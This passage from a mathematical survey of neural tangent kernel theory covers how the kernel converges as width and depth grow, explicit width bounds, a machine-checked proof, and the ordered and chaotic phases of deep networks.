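to the kernel, where $\Theta^{(L)}_{ij}$ is the kernel entry that links neurons $i$ and $j$ as outputs of the network below. In a sequential limit, $n$ stays fixed while every such entry goes to zero, so $R$ vanishes. In a joint limit there are about $n^2$ entries, each of order $1/\sqrt n$. If all the terms had the same sign, $R$ would be of order $n^2\times\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\tfrac1n=\sqrt n$, and the kernel would diverge.

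This does not happen, because the random signs of the weights $W_i$ make most of the terms cancel, as in the variance bound given earlier for the induction step. Averaged over the weights, a product of two terms in $R^2$ is zero unless both involve the same two neurons, which leaves about $2n^2$ of the $n^4$ products. If $c$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\sigma$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]\le 2c^4\,v_L,\qquad v_L=\mathbb{E}\big[(\Theta^{(L)}_{ij})^2\big]\quad(i\neq j).$$

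So the whole sum is typically no larger than a single one of its kernel entries, up to a constant factor.

This calculation takes for granted that the entries are of order $1/\sqrt n$, but the same method proves it. For two different outputs, the two sets of outgoing weights are independent of each other, so only the squares of the individual terms survive. The result is

$$v_{\ell+1}\le c^4\Big(v_\ell+\frac{D_\ell}{n_\ell}\Big),\qquad v_1=0,$$

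where $D_\ell$ is the mean square of a diagonal entry, which stays bounded at fixed depth. Applying this bound repeatedly gives a $v_L$ that is at most a sum of terms of order $1/n_1,\dots,1/n_{L-1}$. No ratio of widths appears, so only the narrowest layer matters.

The equal pairs are not a problem either. Given the activations of the layer below, the preactivations of a layer are independent and exactly Gaussian at any width, so the law of large numbers applies even when the lower layers have finite width. By induction, we can replace the diagonal entries $\Theta^{(L)}_{ii}$ with their limit, with an error that vanishes. Theorem 1 therefore holds in the strong sense.

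The cancellation is substantial even in small networks. In a network with two hidden ReLU layers of width $n$ and $\beta=0.1$, the kernel of a point on the unit circle with itself has a limit of about 0.40. The absolute values of the terms in $R$ add up to about 0.46 at width 100 and 4.6 at width 10,000, but the signed terms typically add up to only 0.026 and 0.0026.

### Joint limits during training

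After the first gradient step, the weights $W_i$ are no longer independent of the layers below, because gradient descent has updated both using the same errors. The part of $R$ that comes from the weights moving is still small, at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. But all $n^2$ entries $\Theta^{(L)}_{ij}$ change as well, and a proof has to control them together.

Several proofs let the widths of all the layers grow together. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* covers widths that grow in proportion, and Huang and Yau's bounds, described in the previous section, assume equal widths and smooth activation functions.

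Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs II* (2020) covers a large class of architectures, including convolutional networks and transformers. Yang writes a network's forward and backward passes as a program made of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each neuron separately. A general theorem gives the limit of any average over neurons that such a program computes, as all widths grow at the same rate. The activation functions and their derivatives may grow at most polynomially. The output weights must have mean zero, be independent of all other parameters and appear nowhere else in the network. These conditions on the output weights allow Yang to treat the weights in the backward pass as if they were independent of those in the forward pass.

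*Tensor Programs II* covers only initialization. In *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021), Yang and Littwin extended the result to training by writing the steps of stochastic gradient descent into the program. The number of steps stays fixed while the widths grow. Like the other limit theorems, this one does not give a width sufficient for a given accuracy.

### An explicit width for ReLU networks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave such a width for ReLU networks. They also regard the 2018 proof as "slightly heuristic". Their networks have $H$ hidden layers, no biases, and an extra factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, which keeps the average squared length of the activations constant. For any two inputs of length at most 1, if

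$$\min_\ell n_\ell\;\ge\;C\,\frac{H^6}{\varepsilon^4}\,\log\frac H\delta$$

for a constant $C$ that they leave unspecified, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the empirical kernel at initialization is within $(H+1)\,\varepsilon$ of its limit. Arora and colleagues call this the weakest notion of limit, and Eilers and colleagues would call it strong. Both mean that only the narrowest layer has to be wide.

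The proof follows the derivatives backwards from the output. Each weight matrix appears in both the forward and backward passes, so the derivatives that arrive from above already depend on the matrix they are about to pass through. The second-moment calculation avoids this problem by working upwards from the input. Arora and colleagues instead handle the dependence with a property of Gaussian matrices. The forward pass at two inputs fixes only the product of the matrix with two activation vectors. In every direction perpendicular to both vectors, the weights are as random as before, so the proof can replace them with an independent copy.

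That leaves the directions of the two activation vectors, whose contribution to the kernel shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. For ReLU, part of this contribution is the network's output divided by the length of an activation vector, because multiplying a layer's activations by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

The width in the theorem grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, rather than the $1/\varepsilon^2$ that random errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ would suggest, because of ReLU's slopes. The probability that a neuron is active on both inputs depends on the arcsine of their correlation, and the arcsine is infinitely steep at $\pm1$. An error of $\varepsilon^2$ in the correlation can cause an error of order $\varepsilon$ in the probability, so the proof needs correlations accurate to about $\varepsilon^2$. For two fixed inputs that are not parallel, the slope of the arcsine is finite and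 this loss does not occur, but the theorem has one bound for all pairs.

With one hidden layer and an input of length 1, the limiting kernel of the input with itself is 2 in this scaling. An error of 1% corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.01$. With $\delta=0.01$ as well, the bound requires a width of about $5\times10^8$ times the unknown constant. A direct calculation of the variance shows that the typical error already falls to 1% at a width of 30,000.

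Arora and colleagues also proved a result for training with squared error. They multiply the output by a small constant $\kappa$, so that the network starts close to zero, and give all hidden layers the same width. The width must exceed some polynomial in $1/\kappa$, the depth, the number of training inputs, $\log(1/\delta)$ and $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. Then, with high probability, the fully trained network's prediction at a given test input is within $\varepsilon$ of the prediction of kernel regression,

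$$\sum_{i,j}\Theta_\infty(x,x_i)\,\big(K_\infty^{-1}\big)_{ij}\,y_j,$$

where $K_\infty$ is the limiting kernel matrix on the training inputs.

Unlike Theorem 2, this result holds for all training times. As long as the kernel matrix stays within $\lambda/2$ of its limit, the training error decays exponentially, so its integral over all time is finite. A small error in the kernel therefore has a limited total effect on the prediction.

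The remaining problem is that ReLU neurons switch on and off during training. Arora and colleagues adapt their estimates from a 2018 paper by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song to limit how many neurons can switch without knowing how far each one moves. Suppose the preactivations of a layer move by $\omega$ in root mean square. A neuron can switch only if its preactivation started within some distance $s$ of zero or moved by more than $s$. A fraction of order $s$ of the neurons start that close. At most a fraction $\omega^2/s^2$ can move further than $s$, since otherwise the mean square would exceed $\omega^2$. The sum of these fractions is smallest for $s$ near $\omega^{2/3}$, so at most a fraction of order $\omega^{2/3}$ of the neurons switch.

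For $\omega=1/\sqrt n$ this fraction is $n^{-1/3}$, which goes to zero as the proof requires. It is larger than the $n^{-1/2}$ from the previous section because that estimate assumed every neuron moves by about the same small amount.

### Finitely many inputs or all of them

Arora and colleagues prove their kernel bound for one pair of inputs. To extend it to a dataset of $N$ inputs, we add up the failure probabilities of the roughly $N^2/2$ pairs, which changes only the logarithm in the width condition. Arora and colleagues point out that this even allows for exponentially many test inputs.

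Uniform convergence is a stronger property, which requires the largest error over all pairs of inputs in a region to go to zero. The usual first step is to cover the region with a fine grid. In $d$ dimensions, a grid with spacing $r$ has about $r^{-d}$ points. The required width grows with the logarithm of that number, $d\log(1/r)$, so it increases by a factor of roughly $d$. The second step is to show that the kernel changes little between neighbouring grid points. For smooth activation functions, bounding the kernel's derivatives is enough. With ReLU, the kernel of a finite network jumps wherever an input crosses the boundary at which a neuron switches on, so a proof also has to limit how many of these boundaries pass between neighbouring points.

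Convergence at individual inputs is enough for a finite training set and any particular test input. Uniform convergence is needed when the loss is an average over a continuous distribution of inputs. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) uses such a loss and proves uniform convergence over a closed and bounded set of inputs for networks with one hidden layer. It also proves that the kernel of a wide network changes very little over a fixed training interval.

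Welper (2024), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Flow Trained Neural Networks*, did the same for deep networks with inputs on a sphere. Welper's bounds control the smoothness of the kernel's error as well as its size. The proof uses chaining, a refinement of the grid argument that uses successively finer grids. The setting is more restricted, because the activation function must be smooth, the hidden layers must have similar widths, and only the last weight matrix below the output layer is trained. On a continuous set of inputs, the kernel's eigenvalues also tend to zero, so there is no smallest one. Welper instead makes an assumption about how slowly the kernel weakens on rough functions. This assumption has only preliminary numerical support for the smooth activation functions that the theorem needs.

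The same distinction arises for the outputs of untrained networks, although the two results below do not concern the tangent kernel. Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, start from a bound on the distance between a network's outputs at $N$ inputs and their Gaussian limit. For polynomial activation functions, this bound grows like $\sqrt{N/n}$, so it is informative only if the number of neurons $n$ exceeds $N$. They remove the dependence on $N$ by measuring the error per input. For one hidden layer, they obtain an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ over any closed and bounded set of inputs. The closest earlier result for deep networks, on a ball and with smooth activation functions, has the much slower rate $n^{-1/8}$, though in a stricter measure of distance.

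### Weights that are not Gaussian

The second-moment calculation only needs independent weights with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment, so the weights need not be Gaussian. Similarly, the theorem for one hidden layer in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* has a condition on moments up to the eighth. In deeper networks, Gaussian weights also make the preactivations of a layer exactly Gaussian given the layer below. With other weights, the preactivations are only approximately Gaussian, and showing this requires a central limit theorem.

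Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, quotes a theorem by Hanin that if the weights are independent and identically distributed with finite moments of every order, the network's outputs converge to a Gaussian process on any closed and bounded set of inputs. For Lipschitz activation functions, Gaussian biases and hidden layers of equal width $n$, Celli shows that the distance to the Gaussian limit at a finite set of inputs is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, with explicit constants. For more than one input, the result also requires conditions on the derivative of the activation function and on the limiting covariance matrix.

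The limiting kernel can depend on the distribution of the weights, because the input dimension $n_0$ stays fixed and so the central limit theorem does not apply to the first layer. Hanin's recursion therefore uses the actual distribution of the first layer's preactivations in the first step and a normal distribution in the later steps.

The limiting kernel is deterministic with either Gaussian or $\pm1$ input weights, but its values can differ. One example is a network with two input dimensions, one hidden ReLU layer, and no biases. If each input weight is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, a neuron is active on both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with probability $1/4$, and the limiting kernel for these inputs is 0.25. If both inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, no neuron is active on both, so the limiting kernel is 0. With Gaussian weights, it is $1/(2\pi)\approx0.16$ before and after the rotation.

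### A machine-checked theorem

Zhu's formal proof in Lean is useful for studying widths because every constant in it is explicit. The network has one hidden layer of width $n$ and uses the paired initialization described earlier, with two copies of each neuron and opposite output weights. The neurons may come from any distribution. Training changes the weights but not the biases. The activation function and its derivative must be bounded, and the derivative must be Lipschitz. These conditions exclude ReLU, but Zhu verified in Lean that tanh satisfies them.

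Let $\lambda_0>0$ be a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the expected kernel matrix, which Zhu assumes rather than proves. If the width meets two explicit conditions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ gradient flow has exactly one solution over any length of time, and the residuals satisfy

$$\lVert r(t)\rVert^2\le\lVert y\rVert^2\,e^{-\lambda_0t/2}.$$

The first condition on the width ensures that the initial kernel matrix $K_0$ is close to its expectation. The difference between them is a sum of $n/2$ independent random matrices $X_i$, one for each pair of neurons. Zhu bounds it with the matrix Bernstein inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent matrices is large. For $N$ training inputs,

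$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\Big\lVert\sum_i X_i\Big\rVert_{op}\ge u\Big)\le4N\exp\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2v+2Ru/3}\Big),$$

where $R$ bounds the size of each matrix and $v$ bounds the variance of the sum. Zhu applies it once to the part of the kernel that comes from the output weights and once to the part from the input weights, allowing each a deviation of $\lambda_0/4$. The smallest eigenvalue of $K_0$ is then at least $\lambda_0/2$.

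The second condition limits how far the kernel drifts during training. The reasoning is at first circular, because the kernel stays put if the neurons move little, the neurons move little if the residuals decay quickly, and the residuals decay quickly if the kernel stays put. A first-exit argument avoids this circularity. Suppose the kernel matrix moves by $\lambda_0/4$ for the first time at some point in training. Until then its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_0/4$, so the residuals have decayed at the stated rate. The integral of the residuals limits how far each neuron can have moved, and for a wide enough network that is too little to move the kernel matrix by $\lambda_0/4$. This contradicts the supposition, so the kernel matrix never moves that far. The version that Zhu first submitted for publication assumed the bound on the neurons' movement, which the final version derives.

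Zhu calculated the required widths for tanh with $\delta=0.01$, labels of typical size 1 and random inputs on a sphere. Each of the first two width ranges in the table runs from the width for the median $\lambda_0$ among ten draws of the inputs to the width for the smallest.

| | 16 inputs in 8 dimensions | 32 inputs in 16 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_0$ | 0.048 to 0.066 | 0.054 to 0.086 |
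| Width for the initial kernel (concentration) | $1.8$ to $2.7\times10^8$ | $3.9$ to $9.0\times10^8$ |
| Width for the drift | $2.5$ to $5.4\times10^{15}$ | $1.0$ to $5.5\times10^{16}$ |
| Concentration within 0.3, usual variance bound | 400,108 | 1,724,321 |
| Concentration within 0.3, sharper variance bound | 7,499 to 11,225 | 14,244 to 18,263 |

The last two rows concern an improvement that Zhu noticed while formalizing the proof. The usual value of $v$ in the Bernstein inequality is calculated as if every pair of neurons contributed a matrix of the largest possible size, all pointing in the same direction. A classical refinement uses the norm of the summed mean squares $\mathbb{E}[X_i^2]$ instead, which reduces the estimated width for the concentration step by a factor of 36 to 53 with 16 inputs and 94 to 121 with 32.

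These factors are numerical estimates from random samples of weights, and the sharper bound is not yet part of the main theorem. A deviation of 0.3 is several times larger than $\lambda_0$, which is too large for the theorem. At a deviation of about $\lambda_0/2$, the sharper bound still requires between 550,000 and 1.9 million neurons. It also does not loosen the drift condition, which is by far the stricter of the two conditions.

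### Why the sufficient widths are so large

Jacot and colleagues saw kernels settle down at a width of 10,000, but Zhu's drift condition requires more than $10^{15}$ neurons for 16 data points. With $\lambda_0=0.048$, the theorem bounds the movement of each neuron by $4{,}000/\sqrt n$, and the resulting change in the kernel matrix by 224 times that, or about $900{,}000/\sqrt n$. This bound must be below $\lambda_0/4=0.012$, so $\sqrt n$ must be at least $7.5\times10^7$, and $n$ at least $5.6\times10^{15}$.

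The bound on the neurons' movement is very loose. If the kernel were constant, the whole parameter vector would move by at most $\lVert y\rVert/\sqrt{\lambda_0}\approx18$, even for the least favourable labels. That is a root mean square of $18/\sqrt n$ per neuron, about 220 times smaller than the bound. The factor of 224 is just as loose, because it comes from assuming that every neuron changes every entry of the kernel matrix by the maximum amount and in the same direction.

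The power of $n$ matters more. For smooth activation functions, most of the changes in the kernel cancel and the drift is of order $1/n$, but Zhu's proof ignores their signs and gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$. A bound of $B/\sqrt n$ falls below a tolerance $\eta$ only when $n$ exceeds $(B/\eta)^2$, while $B/n$ requires only that $n$ exceed $B/\eta$. With the same constant $B$, the drift condition would require $7.5\times10^7$ neurons instead of $5.6\times10^{15}$.

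ReLU proofs lose powers of $n$ in a similar way. The counting argument allows a fraction $n^{-1/3}$ of the neurons to switch. If a proof then bounds the change in the kernel by the length of the difference between the current and initial gradient vectors, as Arora and colleagues do, the bound scales as the square root of that fraction, $n^{-1/6}$. With all constants set to 1, this bound reaches 0.01 at a width of $10^{12}$, while the previous section's estimate, $n^{-1/2}$, reaches it at a width of 10,000.

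The standard bound on how far a network departs from its linearization also depends on how we measure distance between parameters. Zhu points out that if we measure a parameter change by the largest change in any one neuron, the network's second derivative can be of order $\sqrt n$, since all neurons may move at once. The standard argument then gives an error bound of order $\sqrt n$, which is useless. With the Euclidean length of the parameter vector, the same argument gives a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$.

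Some of the gap, though, comes from different standards of accuracy. A kernel looks stable in a plot if its values change by only a few percent. The convergence proofs require an error below the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which governs the slowest component of training and can be far smaller than the matrix's entries. The theorems show that these widths are sufficient, but not that a narrower network must fail.

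Modest widths also seem too small for some purposes. Arora and colleagues computed the kernels of randomly initialized convolutional networks with 128 channels, the counterpart of width in these networks, and used them to tell aeroplanes from cars in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For plain networks with 3 to 21 layers, the random kernels reached 85% to 89% accuracy, against 92% to 93% for the exact limiting kernels. For networks that average their last features over the whole image, the random kernels reached only 51% to 57% at depths from 3 to 11, little better than chance, while the limiting kernels reached 71% to 95%. At a depth of 21, the random kernel's accuracy rose to 91%, which Arora and colleagues do not explain.

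## What happens when depth grows with width

Jacot and colleagues fix the depth $L$ before they let the widths grow, so their theorems describe networks much wider than they are deep. If depth and width go to infinity together, the kernel can stay random in the limit, because each layer multiplies the signal by a slightly random factor and these factors compound with depth.

### Random factors that multiply

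Take a ReLU network with one output, no biases and hidden layers of equal width $n$. Give the weights the same extra factor of $\sqrt2$ as in Arora and colleagues' networks. Up to a constant, the kernel of an input with itself is then

$$\Theta(x,x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}F_\ell\,B_\ell,$$

where $F_\ell$ is the mean squared activation entering weight layer $\ell$, and $B_\ell$ is the squared length of the output's derivative with respect to the preactivations leaving it. $F_\ell$ is a product of one random factor for each hidden layer below, which the forward pass supplies. $B_\ell$ is a product of one random factor for each hidden layer above, from the backward pass. Every term in the sum therefore contains $L-1$ random factors, one per hidden layer.

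Each factor is an average over $n$ neurons. In the forward pass, a neuron contributes $2g^2$ if $g>0$ and nothing otherwise, where $g$ is a standard normal variable. This contribution has mean 1 and mean square 6, so the factor has mean 1 and the variance of $5/n$ mentioned earlier. The backward factors have the same mean and variance. Factors from different layers are almost uncorrelated, so the mean square of a whole term, divided by its squared mean, is about

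$$\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L-1}\approx e^{5L/n}.$$

At fixed depth, this ratio tends to 1 as $n$ grows, and the randomness disappears, as in Theorem 1. If $L/n$ tends to a positive number $\lambda$, the ratio tends to $e^{5\lambda}$ and the randomness remains.

The sum varies somewhat less than a single term. Two terms may contain the forward factor of a layer in one case and the backward factor of the same layer in the other, and the product of these two has mean $1+1/n$ instead of $1+5/n$. Combining the moments in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* gives

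$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta]^2}\approx\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{\ell,\ell'=1}^{L}\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)^{L-1-|\ell-\ell'|}\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)^{|\ell-\ell'|}\;\to\;\frac{e^{5\lambda}}{2\lambda}\Big(1-\frac{1-e^{-4\lambda}}{4\lambda}\Big).$$

This ratio, called the dispersion of the kernel, equals 1 for a deterministic kernel. With one hidden layer, the sum gives a relative variance of $3/n$, which matches the direct calculation for ReLU at the start. For a deep network with small $L/n$, the relative variance is about $\tfrac{11}{3}L/n$. The table shows the standard deviation of $\Theta(x,x)$ as a percentage of its mean.

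| Depth | Width 100 | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 61% | 18% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 690% | 66% | 19% |

If a network of depth 10 is made ten times deeper and ten times wider, the kernel's percentage deviation hardly changes. Jacot and colleagues saw nearly identical kernels in networks of depth 4 and width 10,000, but at depth 100 the same width still leaves a deviation of 19%.

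The 690% comes mostly from rare networks with very large kernels. The logarithm of a term is a sum of $L-1$ small random contributions, so it is roughly normal, with mean $-\tfrac52L/n$ and variance $5L/n$. At depth 100 and width 100, the median of a term is therefore $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, of its mean. A typical network of this shape has a much smaller kernel than the limiting formula predicts, although the average over all networks matches the formula.

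### The theorem of Hanin and Nica

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, first proved the exponential dependence on $L/n$. They study ReLU networks with the same weight scaling as above and trainable biases initialized at zero. The weights may come from any symmetric distribution with a density and a finite fourth moment. The average of $\Theta(x,x)$ is proportional to depth and independent of width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, also found no finite-width corrections on the kernel's diagonal for scale-invariant activation functions such as ReLU.

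For the second moment, Hanin and Nica obtain

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]^2}\simeq e^{5L/n}\,\Big(1+O\big(L/n^2\big)\Big),$$

where $\simeq$ means that the two sides differ at most by constant factors that do not depend on $L$ or $n$. The proof writes the kernel as a sum over paths through the network and counts how often several paths pass through the same neuron. With unequal widths, the sum $\sum_\ell 1/n_\ell$ over the layers replaces $L/n$, so a single layer of width 10 adds as much randomness as 100 layers of width 1,000.

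The bound's unspecified constants matter when $L/n$ is small. Hanin and Nica write that the kernel's standard deviation is at least as large as its mean whenever $L/n$ is bounded away from zero, but a bound up to constants does not imply this. According to the exact limit above, the kernel is still random at smaller ratios, but its standard deviation is below its mean until $L/n\approx0.19$.

They also calculated how much the kernel changes in the first step of gradient descent on a single input with squared error. Relative to the mean of the kernel, the average change is, again up to constants,

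$$\eta\,\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $n_0$ the input dimension. At fixed depth, this is of order $1/n$, like the drift of smooth networks. If $L$, $n$ and $n_0$ all grow in proportion, it does not vanish. The comparison holds $\eta$ constant, however, while the kernel itself grows like $L$, so a learning rate that keeps training stable would have to fall roughly like $1/L$, which removes one power of $L$.

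Hanin and Nica point out that gradient descent becomes numerically unstable in these networks unless $L/n$ is fairly small. They conjecture that, for some small but positive values of $L/n$, a network still trains reliably and its kernel adapts to the data.

### Order, chaos and the edge between them

The factor of $\sqrt2$ in the weights is a special choice. In general, let the weights have variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. At infinite width, passing a derivative back through one layer multiplies its mean square by

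$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)^2],$$

where $u$ is a normal variable with the variance of that layer's preactivations. If $\chi<1$, gradients shrink exponentially with depth and the network is in the ordered phase. If $\chi>1$, they grow exponentially and it is in the chaotic phase. The boundary $\chi=1$ is the edge of chaos. For ReLU, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(u)^2]=\tfrac12$, so the edge is at $\sigma_w^2=2$. Jacot and colleagues use $\sigma_w^2=1$, which puts both ReLU and tanh networks in the ordered phase.

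Seleznova and Kutyniok (2020), in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, measured the dispersion of the kernel in all three cases. They used ReLU and tanh networks with widths from 50 to 500 and drew 200 random networks per setting. In the ordered phase, the dispersion stayed close to 1 at every depth. In the chaotic phase, it grew exponentially with $L/n$. At the edge of chaos, the kernel's standard deviation was a fraction of its mean even in their deep networks.

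The 2022 paper *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* proves corresponding limits for ReLU networks with trainable biases initialized at zero. When $L/n\to\lambda$, the dispersion in the chaotic phase tends to the limit given earlier for networks without biases. At the edge of chaos, the dispersion also grows exponentially, but its limit depends on the ratio of input dimension to width and reduces to the chaotic-phase limit when that ratio goes to zero. In the ordered phase, the dispersion tends to 1. Simulations with 500 random networks per setting agree well with these limits.

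For ReLU, the good behaviour of the ordered phase depends on the biases. Without them, multiplying all weights by a constant only multiplies the whole kernel by a constant, so the relative variance is the same in all three phases. With them, consider the derivative with respect to a bias in layer $\ell$. It contains only the backward factors from the layers above, and its mean square shrinks by a factor of $a=\sigma_w^2/2$ for each of those layers. The biases of the last few layers therefore dominate the kernel of a deep network, and they involve only a few random factors. Adding up their contributions gives a relative variance of about

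$$\frac{5a^2}{(1-a^2)\,n}$$

at large depth. For $\sigma_w^2=1$ this is $1.7/n$, a standard deviation of 13% at width 100 whether the network has 50 layers or 500. The expression diverges as $a$ approaches 1, which fits the paper's finding that finite networks become more variable near the edge. If the layers get wider towards the output, the dispersion in the ordered phase can even fall with depth.

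These results concern an input paired with itself. For two different inputs, the paper proves only that the dispersion is at most 16 times as large in the joint limit. This bound is too loose to show that the kernel is nearly deterministic. In the paper's experiments, the dispersion for different inputs was only slightly higher than for identical ones.

Seleznova and Kutyniok also trained networks of width 256 on 128 MNIST images and measured the change in the kernel matrix relative to its initial norm. The change was small at every depth in the ordered phase and grew with depth in the chaotic phase. At the edge of chaos, it was larger than in the ordered phase but stayed well below 1. All networks were trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for at most 100,000 steps. Most ordered networks of depth 20 did not reach a low training loss within that limit, so some of the stable kernels belong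 to networks that had learned little.

The later theory covers only the first gradient step on one input. At a constant learning rate, the expected relative change in $\Theta(x,x)$ tends to infinity in the chaotic phase and to zero in the ordered phase. Over a full training run, however, the kernel can change noticeably even in the ordered phase, as it did when Seleznova and Kutyniok trained ReLU networks of depth 20 and width 300 on MNIST with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. The kernel's values for pairs of images from the same class grew relative to those for pairs from different classes.

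### When the width is infinite first

Depth also changes the deterministic limiting kernel. In *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) first took the width to infinity, then studied the recursion for the limiting kernel as depth grows. In every phase, the kernel loses almost all information about which inputs are similar.

ReLU at the edge of chaos is a case in which we can follow this by hand. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the activation vectors of two inputs. When $\theta$ is small, the next layer reduces it to about $\theta-\theta^2/(3\pi)$, so after $k$ layers it is about $3\pi/k$. The slope factor in the kernel recursion, including the factor of 2 from the weights, is $1-\theta/\pi\approx1-3/k$. Multiplying these factors from layer $\ell$ to the output gives about $(\ell/L)^3$, and the kernel for two inputs of equal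 length is therefore proportional to

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{\ell}{L}\Big)^3\approx\frac L4.$$

For an input with itself, all the factors are 1 and the sum is $L$. So in a very deep network, the kernel between any two different directions is about a quarter of its value for an input with itself, however similar the directions are. Hayou and colleagues prove that the kernel divided by $L$ approaches a limit of this form, with an error of order $\log(L)/L$. *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* also gives a quarter as the lower bound for the ratio of the two averages when depth and width grow together.

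A kernel matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $\tfrac14$ everywhere else is positive definite, so training with it can fit any labels. But a new input has kernel value $\tfrac14$ with every training input, so the kernel's part of the prediction is the same for all new inputs.

Away from the edge of chaos, the kernel values for pairs of different inputs approach a constant exponentially fast with depth. In the ordered phase, the diagonal approaches the same constant, so the kernel matrix becomes nearly singular and training can no longer separate the inputs. Hayou and colleagues conclude that the matrix also degenerates in the chaotic phase, but their proposition covers only pairs of different inputs. The diagonal grows exponentially in that phase, and Seleznova and Kutyniok find that the matrix is well-conditioned. A network in the chaotic phase can fit its training data but still generalizes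 poorly.

Hayou and colleagues compared networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with predictions made from the limiting kernel using 10,000 MNIST images. The table gives test accuracies for fully connected ReLU networks. "Chance" means about 10%.

| Depth | Kernel, edge of chaos | Kernel, ordered phase | Trained network, edge of chaos | Trained network, ordered phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
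| 3 | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 30 | 97.0% | chance | 97.6% | chance |
| 300 | chance | chance | 98.1% | chance |

The ordered networks had $\sigma_w=0.1$, which is very far from the edge of chaos, so milder settings would probably fail at greater depths. The comparison at depth 300 is more informative. The actual network learns well at the edge of chaos, but its infinite-width kernel is useless there, so a fixed limiting kernel cannot explain how that network learns.

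### Making later layers wider

The shrinking angles also affect how wide a deep network must be for its kernel to match the limit. In *MLPs at the EOC*, Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025) studied this for activation functions of the form $\sigma(u)=au+b|u|$ at the edge of chaos. These include ReLU ($a=b=\tfrac12$) and the absolute value ($a=0$, $b=1$).

They let hidden layer $k$ have width $k^2m$, so that later layers are much wider. For $N$ training inputs of length at most 1, no two of them parallel, and a single output, they prove that with probability at least $1-O(1/m)$

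$$\frac1N\lVert K_0-K_\infty\rVert_{op}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\Delta^{-2}+(1+\log L)\,L\Big)\,\kappa^2\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(LN)\,\log m}{m}},$$

where $K_0$ and $K_\infty$ are the initial and limiting kernel matrices, and

$$\Delta=\frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2},\qquad\kappa=\frac{|a|+|b|}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}.$$

The bound grows slightly faster than $L$, but the kernel itself grows like $L$, so the relative error increases only logarithmically with depth. By contrast, the general ReLU bound of Arora and colleagues requires every layer's width to be proportional to $L^6$.

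Widths of $k^2m$ are more than enough to control the random lengths. The sum of $1/n_k$ over all layers, which replaces $L/n$ in Hanin and Nica's formula, is less than $1.65/m$ at any depth. The quadratic growth is meant to control the angles. The angle between two inputs shrinks like $1/k$, so a random error that is harmless in an early layer can be large relative to the angle in a later one. Terjék and González-Sánchez argue that quadratic growth is both necessary and sufficient for the angles to follow their limit. They tested this in 32-layer absolute-value networks, using 1,000 random pairs of MNIST images. They tracked the reciprocal of the distance between the two normalized activation vectors, a quantity that grows linearly with depth in the limit. With quadratic widths, its error was about the same in every layer. The error grew linearly with depth when widths were proportional to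 $k$, and quadratically when widths were constant.

This accuracy requires a very large network. With $m=100$ and 32 layers, the last hidden layer has 96,100 neurons, and the weight matrix below it has 8.6 billion entries.

The absolute value has better constants than ReLU, with $\Delta=1$ and $\kappa^2=1$ instead of $\Delta=\tfrac12$ and $\kappa^2=2$. This alone does not prove that its kernel is closer to the limit, because the bound is only an upper limit and omits a constant factor. However, the random factors from the start of this section also vary less for the absolute value. A ReLU neuron is either off or on, which adds randomness, while an absolute-value neuron always has a slope of $+1$ or $-1$, whose square is 1. Its forward contribution is $g^2$, with variance 2 instead of 5, so the mean square of a product of factors grows like $e^{2L/n}$ instead of $e^{5L/n}$. With one hidden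 layer, the relative variance of $\Theta(x,x)$ is $1/n$, a third of the value for ReLU.

The theorem covers only initialization. It applies equally to scalings under which the kernel later stays fixed and to scalings under which it changes.

### Nearly deterministic at the start, but not constant

In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Their networks had tanh activations, 2 to 32 convolutional layers and 16 to 256 channels per layer ($C$ below). They set the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ to 1 for the ordered phase, 3.44 for the edge of chaos and 5 for the chaotic phase, with a bias variance of 1.

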